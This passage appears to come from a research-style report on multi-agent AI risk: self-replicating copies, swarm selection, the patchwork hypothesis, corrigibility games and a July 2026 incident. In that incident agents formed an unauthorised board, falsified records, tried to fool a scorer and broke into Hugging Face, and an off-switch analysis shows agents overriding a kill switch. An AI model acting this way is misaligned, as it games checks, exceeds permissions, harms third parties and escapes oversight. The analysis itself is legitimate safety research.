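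For frontier models, the main obstacle is K. The forum essay *The Next Ecology* puts the hardware needed to run one at "something like a million dollar GPU cluster", a set of specialised processors. At a shutdown rate of 4% a day, each copy would have to make a profit of more than $40,000 a day. Claude Opus 4.6 gained about $21 a day in the simulated vending business. The copy would also need the model's weights, which the developer guards. Renting the hardware would lower K but raise c. Stealing computing time would lower both, but it would give the machines' owners a reason to look for the thief, which might raise the shutdown rate, δ.

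Small open models face the opposite problem. K and c are low, because anyone can download the weights and run them on cheap machines, but r is low too. A small model is worse at finding and finishing paid work, and a customer who likes its output can download the same model and run it for c. This competition pushes r down towards c and leaves little to spend on copies. Fraud would avoid that limit but raise δ.

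Large open models fall between these cases. *The Next Ecology* names Kimi K3 as the first open model capable enough to be a threat in this way, and says the only remaining question is when the hardware becomes affordable. It suggests that a model could plausibly earn enough in a month to pay for its own subscription, and predicts self-replicating weights by the end of 2027. This forecast is based on judgement and a query to a forecasting service, with no measurements of what agents earn. The price of a subscription is also a poor estimate of c, because many customers share the cost of the hardware, whereas a copy on its own server has to pay for all of it.

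The shutdown rate is the least certain of the four numbers, since neither Vending-Bench nor RepliBench measures it. AISI's incident offers a rough comparison. The unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. If copies lasted only three days on average, the one in the illustration would have to clear more than $133 a day instead of $16. But those agents were running on the institute's own machines, where staff could turn them off. A copy that had rented a server under a false name might last much longer.

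### Whether selection favours ambitious goals

Copies that spread faster come to make up more of the population. In Tierra, this was enough to produce parasites from programs that had no goals. Anderson argues that the same process will tend to favour ambitious goals in groups of language-model agents, which he calls swarms. He says his argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on indirect takeover risk from agent swarms.

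An agent with a modest goal can usually achieve it alone, while one with an ambitious goal is more likely to run short of computing power or permissions and look to other agents for help. Once a group has formed, Anderson suggests more tentatively, its goals may drift. A member that picks up a more ambitious goal has more reason to win over the others, so that goal is the most likely to spread. Finally, when groups are destroyed, deliberately or by accident, the more persistent and better hidden ones will survive.

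Anderson calls the evidence from the Hugging Face attack mixed. The agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, as his account of formation predicts. The group was also persistent, since the agents eventually set up their message board again after OpenAI cleared it without noticing what it was. But the group's goal did not grow beyond getting the answers to their cybersecurity test. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce at present. He expects all these effects to strengthen as agents become more capable.

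The weakest step is from persistence to ambition. A group can pursue a small goal persistently, as this one did. Ambition can also be a handicap, as the growth condition shows. Suppose some copies in the earlier example spend $5 a day on a grand project of their own. The $15 they have left for new copies adds 3.75% a day against losses of 4%, so they slowly die out, while copies that spend everything on copying grow by 1% a day. Selection among self-funding copies would favour an ambitious goal only if pursuing it also raised their earnings, made copies cheaper or helped them avoid being shut down. Seeking influence over banks might do one of these things, but proving theorems would not unless someone paid for the proofs.

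Selection also needs differences that pass from one copy to the next. Copies with the same weights differ only in their instructions and notes, which leaves less to select from than in Tierra, where errors kept changing the code. *The Next Ecology* describes how a model in control of its own server could get around this by deliberately making several altered versions of itself and seeing which does best. Anderson points to a slower route through training. Reports of the Hugging Face attack will probably enter the training data for future models, and at least some OpenAI models interacted with the swarm while they were in training. He doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could make each generation of models more likely to form swarms than the last.

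For now, people do most of the selecting, since developers decide which models to release and customers decide which to run. A firm that chose its purchasing agent by profit in the vending simulation would have picked one of the earlier models that deceived suppliers and customers over Opus 4.8. If enough firms chose that way, deceptive agents would become more common even if none of them copied itself.

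## When a group can do what no member can

A collective capability is something a group of agents can do that no member could do alone with the same budget. The definition holds the budget fixed because a hundred agents will outdo one at almost anything if they also get a hundred times the computing time. Copies of an agent can do more work than one, but mostly of the same kind, while agents with different tools or knowledge may together do something new. In the market for computing time, for example, one bidding program could plan and another could pay. A group with a collective capability could be dangerous even though each member is too limited to do serious harm.

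### Services and patchworks

Eric Drexler, who co-wrote *Comparative Ecology* in 1988, returned to the subject in a 2019 technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He observed that studies of very advanced AI usually imagined a single mind pursuing goals, an idea borrowed from models of human decision-makers. He proposed looking at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do.

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of workshop slides, Drexler describes AI systems as services because they are products of research and development that perform tasks. In time, he argues, they will automate the tasks that people do. These include the tasks that make up research and development, so the technology can then improve itself. Together, the services can cover any task, because existing services can develop any that are missing. Drexler identifies general intelligence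 with this ability to develop new services, and no single system has to possess it.

Suppose a hospital needs a better way to schedule its operating theatres. One service writes a scheduling program, another tests it, and the hospital runs it. Neither service needs a goal beyond its own task. The forum encyclopedia entry *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler as saying that agents are one class of product in this model, and that progress doesn't depend on them. People could then have general ability on demand without building a system that pursues its own goals across every field.

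*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post by someone who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, was sceptical about many of his conclusions. One obvious difficulty is demand, because bounded services may serve a hospital well, but a person who wants more money has a reason to buy an agent that will earn it by any means with little supervision. A customer can also build an agent by chaining together services that have no goals, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 about their own proposal.

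In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a similar picture but are more worried. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Their patchwork hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a coordinated group of agents, each of which falls short of it.

The argument starts from the fact that current models are uneven: they can reason at doctoral level and then make an embarrassing mistake on something easy. Scaffolding makes agents more uneven, because software that helps with one kind of work may hurt another. Buyers add to this, since a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs. The market therefore fills with agents that have different strengths. If standard protocols let these agents find and message one another, an agent that lacks a skill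 can hand the task to another, split it up, or buy the skill. The network then becomes more capable as its connections multiply, even if no individual agent improves.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of the four agents involved could have written alone. Agent A asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results.

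They think the change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that divides up the work and assigns it. The cost of connecting agents to existing businesses might delay it, much as electricity took a long time to change how factories worked. People might supply what the agents lack, such as legal standing, a trusted name or physical labor, without knowing what the system is for. Because nobody would have built the system deliberately, people might not notice it at first.

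In both Drexler's model and the patchwork, general ability can come from limited parts. People direct the parts in Drexler's model by calling on services, whereas agents in the patchwork call on one another and may form something like a corporation, which acts as a unit although no member controls it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore regard safety as closer to governing an economy than to controlling a mind, and they propose confining agents to supervised markets.

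*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a way to tell such cases apart. It treats a group as an agent when assuming that the group's joint actions are rational and goal-directed makes it possible to predict what the group does. The hospital's services would not count as an agent, because their behaviour is better predicted from the hospital's requests than from any goal of the group. A set of trading agents that regained its share of the market after every setback might count as one, whatever its members were instructed to do. A group that is not an agent can still do harm. The May 2010 crash, for example, can be explained without attributing a common goal to the programs involved.

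The report example is already dated, since one agent can now search, read filings and run code alone. Tomašev and colleagues also cited time horizons of less than three hours, which have since grown many times over. If single agents keep gaining the skills they lack, groups will have less of an advantage in skill. But differences in access will remain. Two equally able agents may hold passwords to different systems, so together they could still complete a task that requires both.

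### What coordination costs

A group can search several places at once, let its members specialise, and pass on what one of them discovers. It also spends effort on messages and spreads its members' errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the balance under a fixed budget. They used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

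- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets members talk directly.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

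| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. The financial work split naturally into regulatory news, company filings and operations, which three agents could study at the same time, but the Minecraft tasks could not be divided this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see it, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

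The messages use up the budget. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns grew with the number of agents n roughly as

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Trials averaged only 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a large team had few left for thinking.

Errors spread too. Kim and colleagues found that independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. The estimates come from an analysis of the agents' working records.

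The study's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But the regression term for the rule is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. The rule is a reasonable guide for deciding how to spend a small budget.

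The fixed budget is a serious limitation for judging safety, because a group that steals or earns computing time can use more. The financial result also supports the patchwork hypothesis less than it seems to. The agents in each team had the same tools and usually the same model, so the gain came from searching in parallel, not from the complementary skills that the hypothesis relies on.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web-research benchmark. For all three companies' models, centralised teams with strong subordinates and a weak orchestrator did better than those with weak subordinates and a strong orchestrator. This is some evidence against a sudden jump from a better orchestrator alone. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) instead presents a theoretical model in which an operator can push a population into a much more capable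 state just by improving how messages travel. Tests of individual agents would not detect this change. Agents below a certain level can't make the jump however well they are organised. The paper concludes that crude agents "sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization".

### Forty-five agents looking for vulnerabilities

In an experiment with a much larger budget, Anthropic researchers gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

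With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million. But roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. In the core code alone, the group found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic judged the two methods comparable.

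The group therefore gained mainly by choosing where to search. Anthropic did not compare it with uncoordinated agents that had the same freedom, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from coordination. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which suggests that some of it did. Anthropic expects such groups to eventually outperform uncoordinated search.

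Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. The group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A defender who used only one method would have missed known kinds of flaws that an attacker could find with the other.

Anderson argues that coordination helps more in a real attack than in a search like this one. A flaw usually sits in one piece of code, where a single agent can find it. An attacker often has to combine several flaws, and models seldom connect findings from different areas unless someone prompts them to. Another agent can do this by asking its neighbour to check for a particular weakness. Agents working in parallel can also do more before the defenders respond. Two methods that cost the same per vulnerability may therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

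### Building one thing together

An agent that misses a flaw does not hinder the others' search, but in most large projects, members depend on each other's work. Anthropic therefore also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. To change the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that someone has to merge into the shared code.

Groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated worst. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but their agents hardly worked together. Each agent avoided conflicts by keeping to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

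All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces were inscrutable. Anthropic had tried naming the teams in advance and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference, which is another reason to doubt that orchestration alone could suddenly make a network generally capable. The results also show that merge rates can be misleading, because Opus 4.8 would have looked well coordinated to anyone who counted only completed changes.

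### Agents that make the same choice

Agents in Anthropic's other experiments showed the same conformity that flooded the job queue, even when they had almost unlimited options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two standard programming projects. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

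Such conformity removes much of the benefit of having more agents. Suppose each of five agents overlooks a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. If they err independently, all five will overlook it about once in 100,000 cases. If half of their errors come from a blind spot in the model they share, all five will overlook it at least 5% of the time, and adding fifty more agents would hardly help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise mentions redundant output and limited diversity, along with coordination overhead, to explain why adding agents stops helping. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it an open question how much more intelligent than its members a group of identical models can become.

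This limits what a hostile group can do, but it also weakens the defence if the monitor runs the same model, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family. He also fears mass misbehaviour in shared environments, which he calls a sudden turn. He says this would require no hidden long-term goal and no agreement among the agents. Evidence that models lack consistent goals across situations would therefore not rule it out.

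*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for groups of varied agents, claiming that innovation comes more from groups than from individuals. It suggests that separate teams can develop an unusual hypothesis that a cautious manager would have suppressed. Mixing models has not yet helped much in tests. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams. Those with an orchestrator did on average 12.6 percentage points worse than uniform teams of the stronger model, while those that debated did 2 points better. If variety does come to help, it will make populations less likely to fail all at once, but it will also make a group with a harmful goal harder to stop.

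### Facts that only one member knows

A group may hold all the knowledge it needs and fail to use it. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about Anna, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Each member therefore prefers Anna, although together they know four good things about Ben and only three about Anna. They will find this out only if each of them mentions the fact that the others lack and the others take it seriously.

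Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, with decisions about hiring, investment and property, and ran 400 episodes for each model. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17–36%. These weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the facts they shared favored the wrong choice.

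For most of these models, four agents working together therefore did worse than one could have done. Adding up what a group's members know will often overestimate what the group can do. This estimate may become more accurate with the next model, though, since Mythos 5 closed most of the gap.

### Consensus and committed minorities

A group without a leader also has to settle on a plan. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) notes that populations of language-model agents can develop shared conventions and collective biases through interaction alone. De Marzo and colleagues (2024) studied how large a group of models can be and still reach consensus. Ashery and colleagues (2025) studied how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention the rest have adopted. Newer models have replaced the ones used in these studies, but simple arithmetic shows why both sizes matter.

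Suppose n agents have no reason to prefer either of two options and choose at random. The share that picks the first will typically differ from half by about 0.5/√n, which is 16 percentage points in a group of ten and 1.6 points in a group of a thousand. If agents join only a clear majority, the small group will soon agree, but the large one may stay divided. Larger groups can reach consensus if their members notice and follow a slight majority.

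To see how a minority can win, suppose that each agent uses whichever convention it met most often among its last three partners, except for a committed share c that always uses the new one. If a share x of the population currently uses the new convention, the chance that at least two of three partners did so is 3x² − 2x³. The population can stay stuck only where

x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

has a solution below 1. Such a solution exists as long as c is at most 1/9. Above that, the new convention spreads to everyone, so a committed group of about 11% can convert the other 89%. If agents go by their last five partners instead, the minority must be about 16.5%. Longer memories make a population harder to capture.

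Real agents don't follow a fixed rule like this, so the percentages are only illustrative. But an agent that can open accounts as easily as the one in AISI's test could create the whole minority itself, and the other agents could not easily tell that one agent was posing as a ninth of the group.

### Safe members, unsafe group

*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a group of safe agents is not safe by default. For example, agents that refuse harmful requests individually may still carry one out as a group. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for an espionage campaign. The hackers had Claude divide the work into tasks that each looked harmless, and other copies of Claude carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the campaign from the individual tasks. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors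 that read each agent's record separately fail to catch attacks divided in this way.

In that case, people deliberately exploited the gap between the agents, but corrigibility can fail in a group without any attacker. Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2015, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the incentives a rational agent has to resist, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists their four conditions: the system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

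Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, use a narrower definition of corrigibility that they can analyse mathematically. An agent may act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. It is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had studied some simpler two-agent cases.

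With a single agent, the action is worth u to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth nothing. The person knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and one worth −1 about 27% of the time. The agent doesn't know u, but believes that it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. By waiting, it lets the person stop a harmful action and risks a mistaken veto of a good one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

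|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

An agent will wait if it is unsure of the value of its action, but not if it is confident and considers the person unreliable.

In the paper's two-agent example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent, and a single manager has a kill switch for both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the firm earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. These values put the limit for waiting at 0.5, just above 0.48, so either agent would wait if the other were off. The table shows what each agent expects from every combination, with agent 1's payoff first.

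| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 does better by launching than by waiting unless agent 2 is off. If agent 1 waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but since agent 1 launches, agent 2 launches too. Launching together is the only pure Nash equilibrium, a combination of definite choices in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents override the manager, although each expects to earn about 0.4 if both wait and much less if both launch.

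An agent in a group judges its action by how much it adds to what the others do. When agent 2 launches, agent 1's launch adds 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, which exceeds the limit for waiting, now only 0.16 after recalculating for the smaller uncertainty. Under this rule, each agent's pessimism about the other campaign makes its own launch look more valuable, so it becomes overconfident enough to act. The example also works for values well below 0.48. With the same budget split, launching together is an equilibrium whenever each agent's optimism about its own campaign, and its matching pessimism about the other, is between 0.3 and 0.5.

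If the two profits added up, agent 1's launch would always add u₁, whatever agent 2 did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of any size is then corrigible exactly when each of its members is. Even a fixed bonus for running both campaigns can break this equivalence. With a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would add 0.55 and stop waiting. They call the additive case "knife-edge" for this reason, but the term is a little too strong. Without the bonus, an agent waits if it expects between −0.5 and 0.5. With it, the range is −0.65 to 0.35, so an agent that expects neither profit nor loss still waits. A small interaction between the agents changes the behavior only of those already near the limit.

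The proof assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. Communication might help them agree to wait. In an earlier version, Agrawal and colleagues used the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems instead. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once, but a country whose system waits while the other acts gets only 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable, so the outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do, and a credible promise to wait could be enough to get both to wait.

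The result also depends on human error. If a manager always chose the best available combination, no agent could gain by acting first, however the campaigns affected each other. Real managers make mistakes, and the less an agent trusts their judgement, the more reason it has to act first.

Language-model agents do not calculate expected payoffs in this way, so the theorem can't predict how often they would override a person. But they do sometimes act first to forestall one another. In Anthropic's migration experiment, agents with administrator permissions locked rivals out of the server. In the advertising example, launching a campaign means overriding the kill switch, so the firm can eliminate the problem by requiring the manager's own login to start any campaign.

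## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, capability by capability

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The group was much larger than those Anthropic's researchers had deliberately formed for the research they published the following month.

Two long accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

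### From a note to an attack

In May, an OpenAI agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a request in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many agents used. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents using the board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic made the store unusable. Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, and they switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realise at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

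The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. The benchmark's makers meant every program to be exploitable through its intended vulnerability, but by an estimate that Wijk and colleagues cite, this is impossible for 30–40% of them.

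On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas in the new store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon discovered how to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability, so they set out to fool the scorer.

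This led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next three days, agents got into the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the breach with its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert.

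### Interpreting: peers and a scorer

The agents found one another from small traces. They noticed that others were fetching packages from the same store and worked out that these were also agents, perhaps with the same task. A conventional program would not have made that inference from the traffic.

PHASEONE10841's first message was a few clipped words that would have meant little to an outsider, but other agents at OpenAI understood it at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest the agents understood it because they were running the same or similar models on the same or similar tasks. In Anthropic's experiments, sharing a model also led agents to repeat one another's mistakes.

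The agents wrongly inferred from the ExploitGym paper that OpenAI would check how each agent obtained its flag. The investigators understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. The inference was reasonable, but hundreds of agents based days of work on it, and it was hard to test because an agent stops running when it submits. This case fits Anderson's warning that agents in one place may all misread their situation together. The error probably made the outcome worse, because agents that knew they could pass would still have cheated on the test but would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face.

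Some of their other guesses had less support. Agents noticed that their environments sometimes restarted, and tried to predict the next restart. One persuaded others to speed up their plans because it expected a wave of restarts, which never came. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems also hosted their target programs, and searched for a connection but found none. PHASEONE10841 thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, when its own message had prompted them.

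### Planning: research that outlasted an agent

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent read the file and skipped an inspection that PHASEONE10841 had already made. This handoff let the research continue beyond one agent's budget, whereas agents in the AI Village wrote handoff notes but seldom reread them.

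The successor considered several ways around the scorer and assigned agents to pursue them in parallel. This work made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began. Some agents learned to falsify parts of their own action records. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all apparently small tests. By 13 July, none of these projects had produced a general way past the scorer.

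Planning contributed less to the attack itself. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. Early on 11 July, one agent showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack. The share soon rose above 90% as agents dropped their other projects. This rush resembles the bursts in Youssefmir and Huberman's model.

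The rush was still effective. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to administrative control over several parts in under 13 hours. Because hundreds of agents were exploring at once, the group could succeed without knowing in advance which route would work, as long as some agent recognised a useful result and told the others. Agents did this repeatedly.

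### Recruiting: assignments and sacrifices

The successor decided early to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took charge of the attack. These figures are rough because the investigators counted the successor's assignments and other agents' assignments by different methods.

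They also sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that led back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. Even 17% would be about 200 of the 1,200 agents.

The successor had no authority over these agents and nothing to pay them with, but it had a large budget, its predecessor's notes, and projects that were supposed to help everyone with an impossible task. OpenAI had also trained the main model to work with other agents, which may have made it more likely to accept assignments. A researcher raised this possibility with the investigators, but it was outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

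The successor assigned long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the scorer would fail KAM1196A anyway, because it had already seen its flag by improper means, while the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget. It seems to have gone ahead, although Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it did.

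This argument worked because of the mistaken belief about the scorer, since an agent that expects to fail loses little by ending its run. Agents were less willing when they thought they had something to lose. The agent that invented one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting it. It had estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10% and saw little to gain. Another agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run early. It gave in after others urged it to make the sacrifice, but it also believed that its chance of passing was already close to zero.

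Recruitment also extended to credentials. When one agent found the Hugging Face logins and posted them, all of the hundreds of agents on the board could use them.

### Coordinating: owners, vetoes and signatures

The many agents working on shared files soon got in one another's way, so they developed rules to prevent this. An agent could claim ownership of a file or project, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because the team had agreed that only the owner would write there. That agent looked up how an earlier agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

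The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment responded to similar surprises with sabotage, but their jobs were incompatible, while most agents on the OpenAI board had the same goal. The board therefore shows that agents can develop workable rules when their goals agree, but it provides little evidence of what they would do if their goals conflicted.

The rules often failed even though the agents shared a goal. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Another asked everyone to hold off, then found that someone had overwritten its work. It suspected recklessness or malice and hurried to reverse the change.

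On 13 July, agents began to sign messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Nineteen agents published keys and signed 429 messages that day, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. A valid signature shows that a message came from whoever holds a particular key, but not that the holder is honest or that two keys belong to different agents. Signing would therefore not have exposed the invented reviewer in AISI's test.

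The rules sometimes prevented harm. One agent found a way to send email and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access, and the first agent complied. The vetoing agent had also found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company. The agents settled the question without asking anyone at OpenAI.

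### What the group added

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their best evidence comes from agents that sacrificed themselves to get information for the others. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't study what the scorer does next. Agents on the board got around this by having a volunteer arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. A dozen or more agents offered files and corrections for one such experiment, which revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A lone agent could not have learned this in the same way, however large its budget.

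For the other milestones, such as shared tools and wider internet access, nobody has tested what one agent could have done with the group's total budget. The investigators acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them from their goal. In Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities, coordinated and independent agents found about equally many per token in the core code, which is a reason for caution about crediting coordination.

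The attack depended heavily on a few agents. The agent that found the credentials also found the first way to read Hugging Face's files, and a second agent was the first to run commands on the company's servers. A single agent as capable as these might have carried out much of the attack alone. The board let other agents use each discovery as soon as one agent posted it.

Sharing discoveries can make a very unlikely attack nearly certain, even if no agent becomes more skilful. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. If 1,200 agents never communicate, the chance that any one of them makes all three is about 0.12%. If they share every discovery, the group is almost certain to have all three, because the chance that all 1,200 miss a particular one is about 6 in a million. The real advantage would be smaller because copies of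 one model tend to miss the same things. A single agent with 1,200 times the budget could also try each step repeatedly, so the example shows the value of sharing, not a collective capability in the strict sense.

### Why so many joined

The investigation identified 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. This is strong evidence that agents in these conditions tend to join an attack, but the rate doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents in general, because the 533 had already chosen to use an unauthorised board, usually after receiving an impossible task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never appeared on the board.

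In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that its user had authorised only the target server. This contradicts early reports that suggested the agents might not have understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote in July that they might not even have considered it cheating. The agents seldom acted on their doubts. At least one called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

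The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity arose | 44 |
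| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

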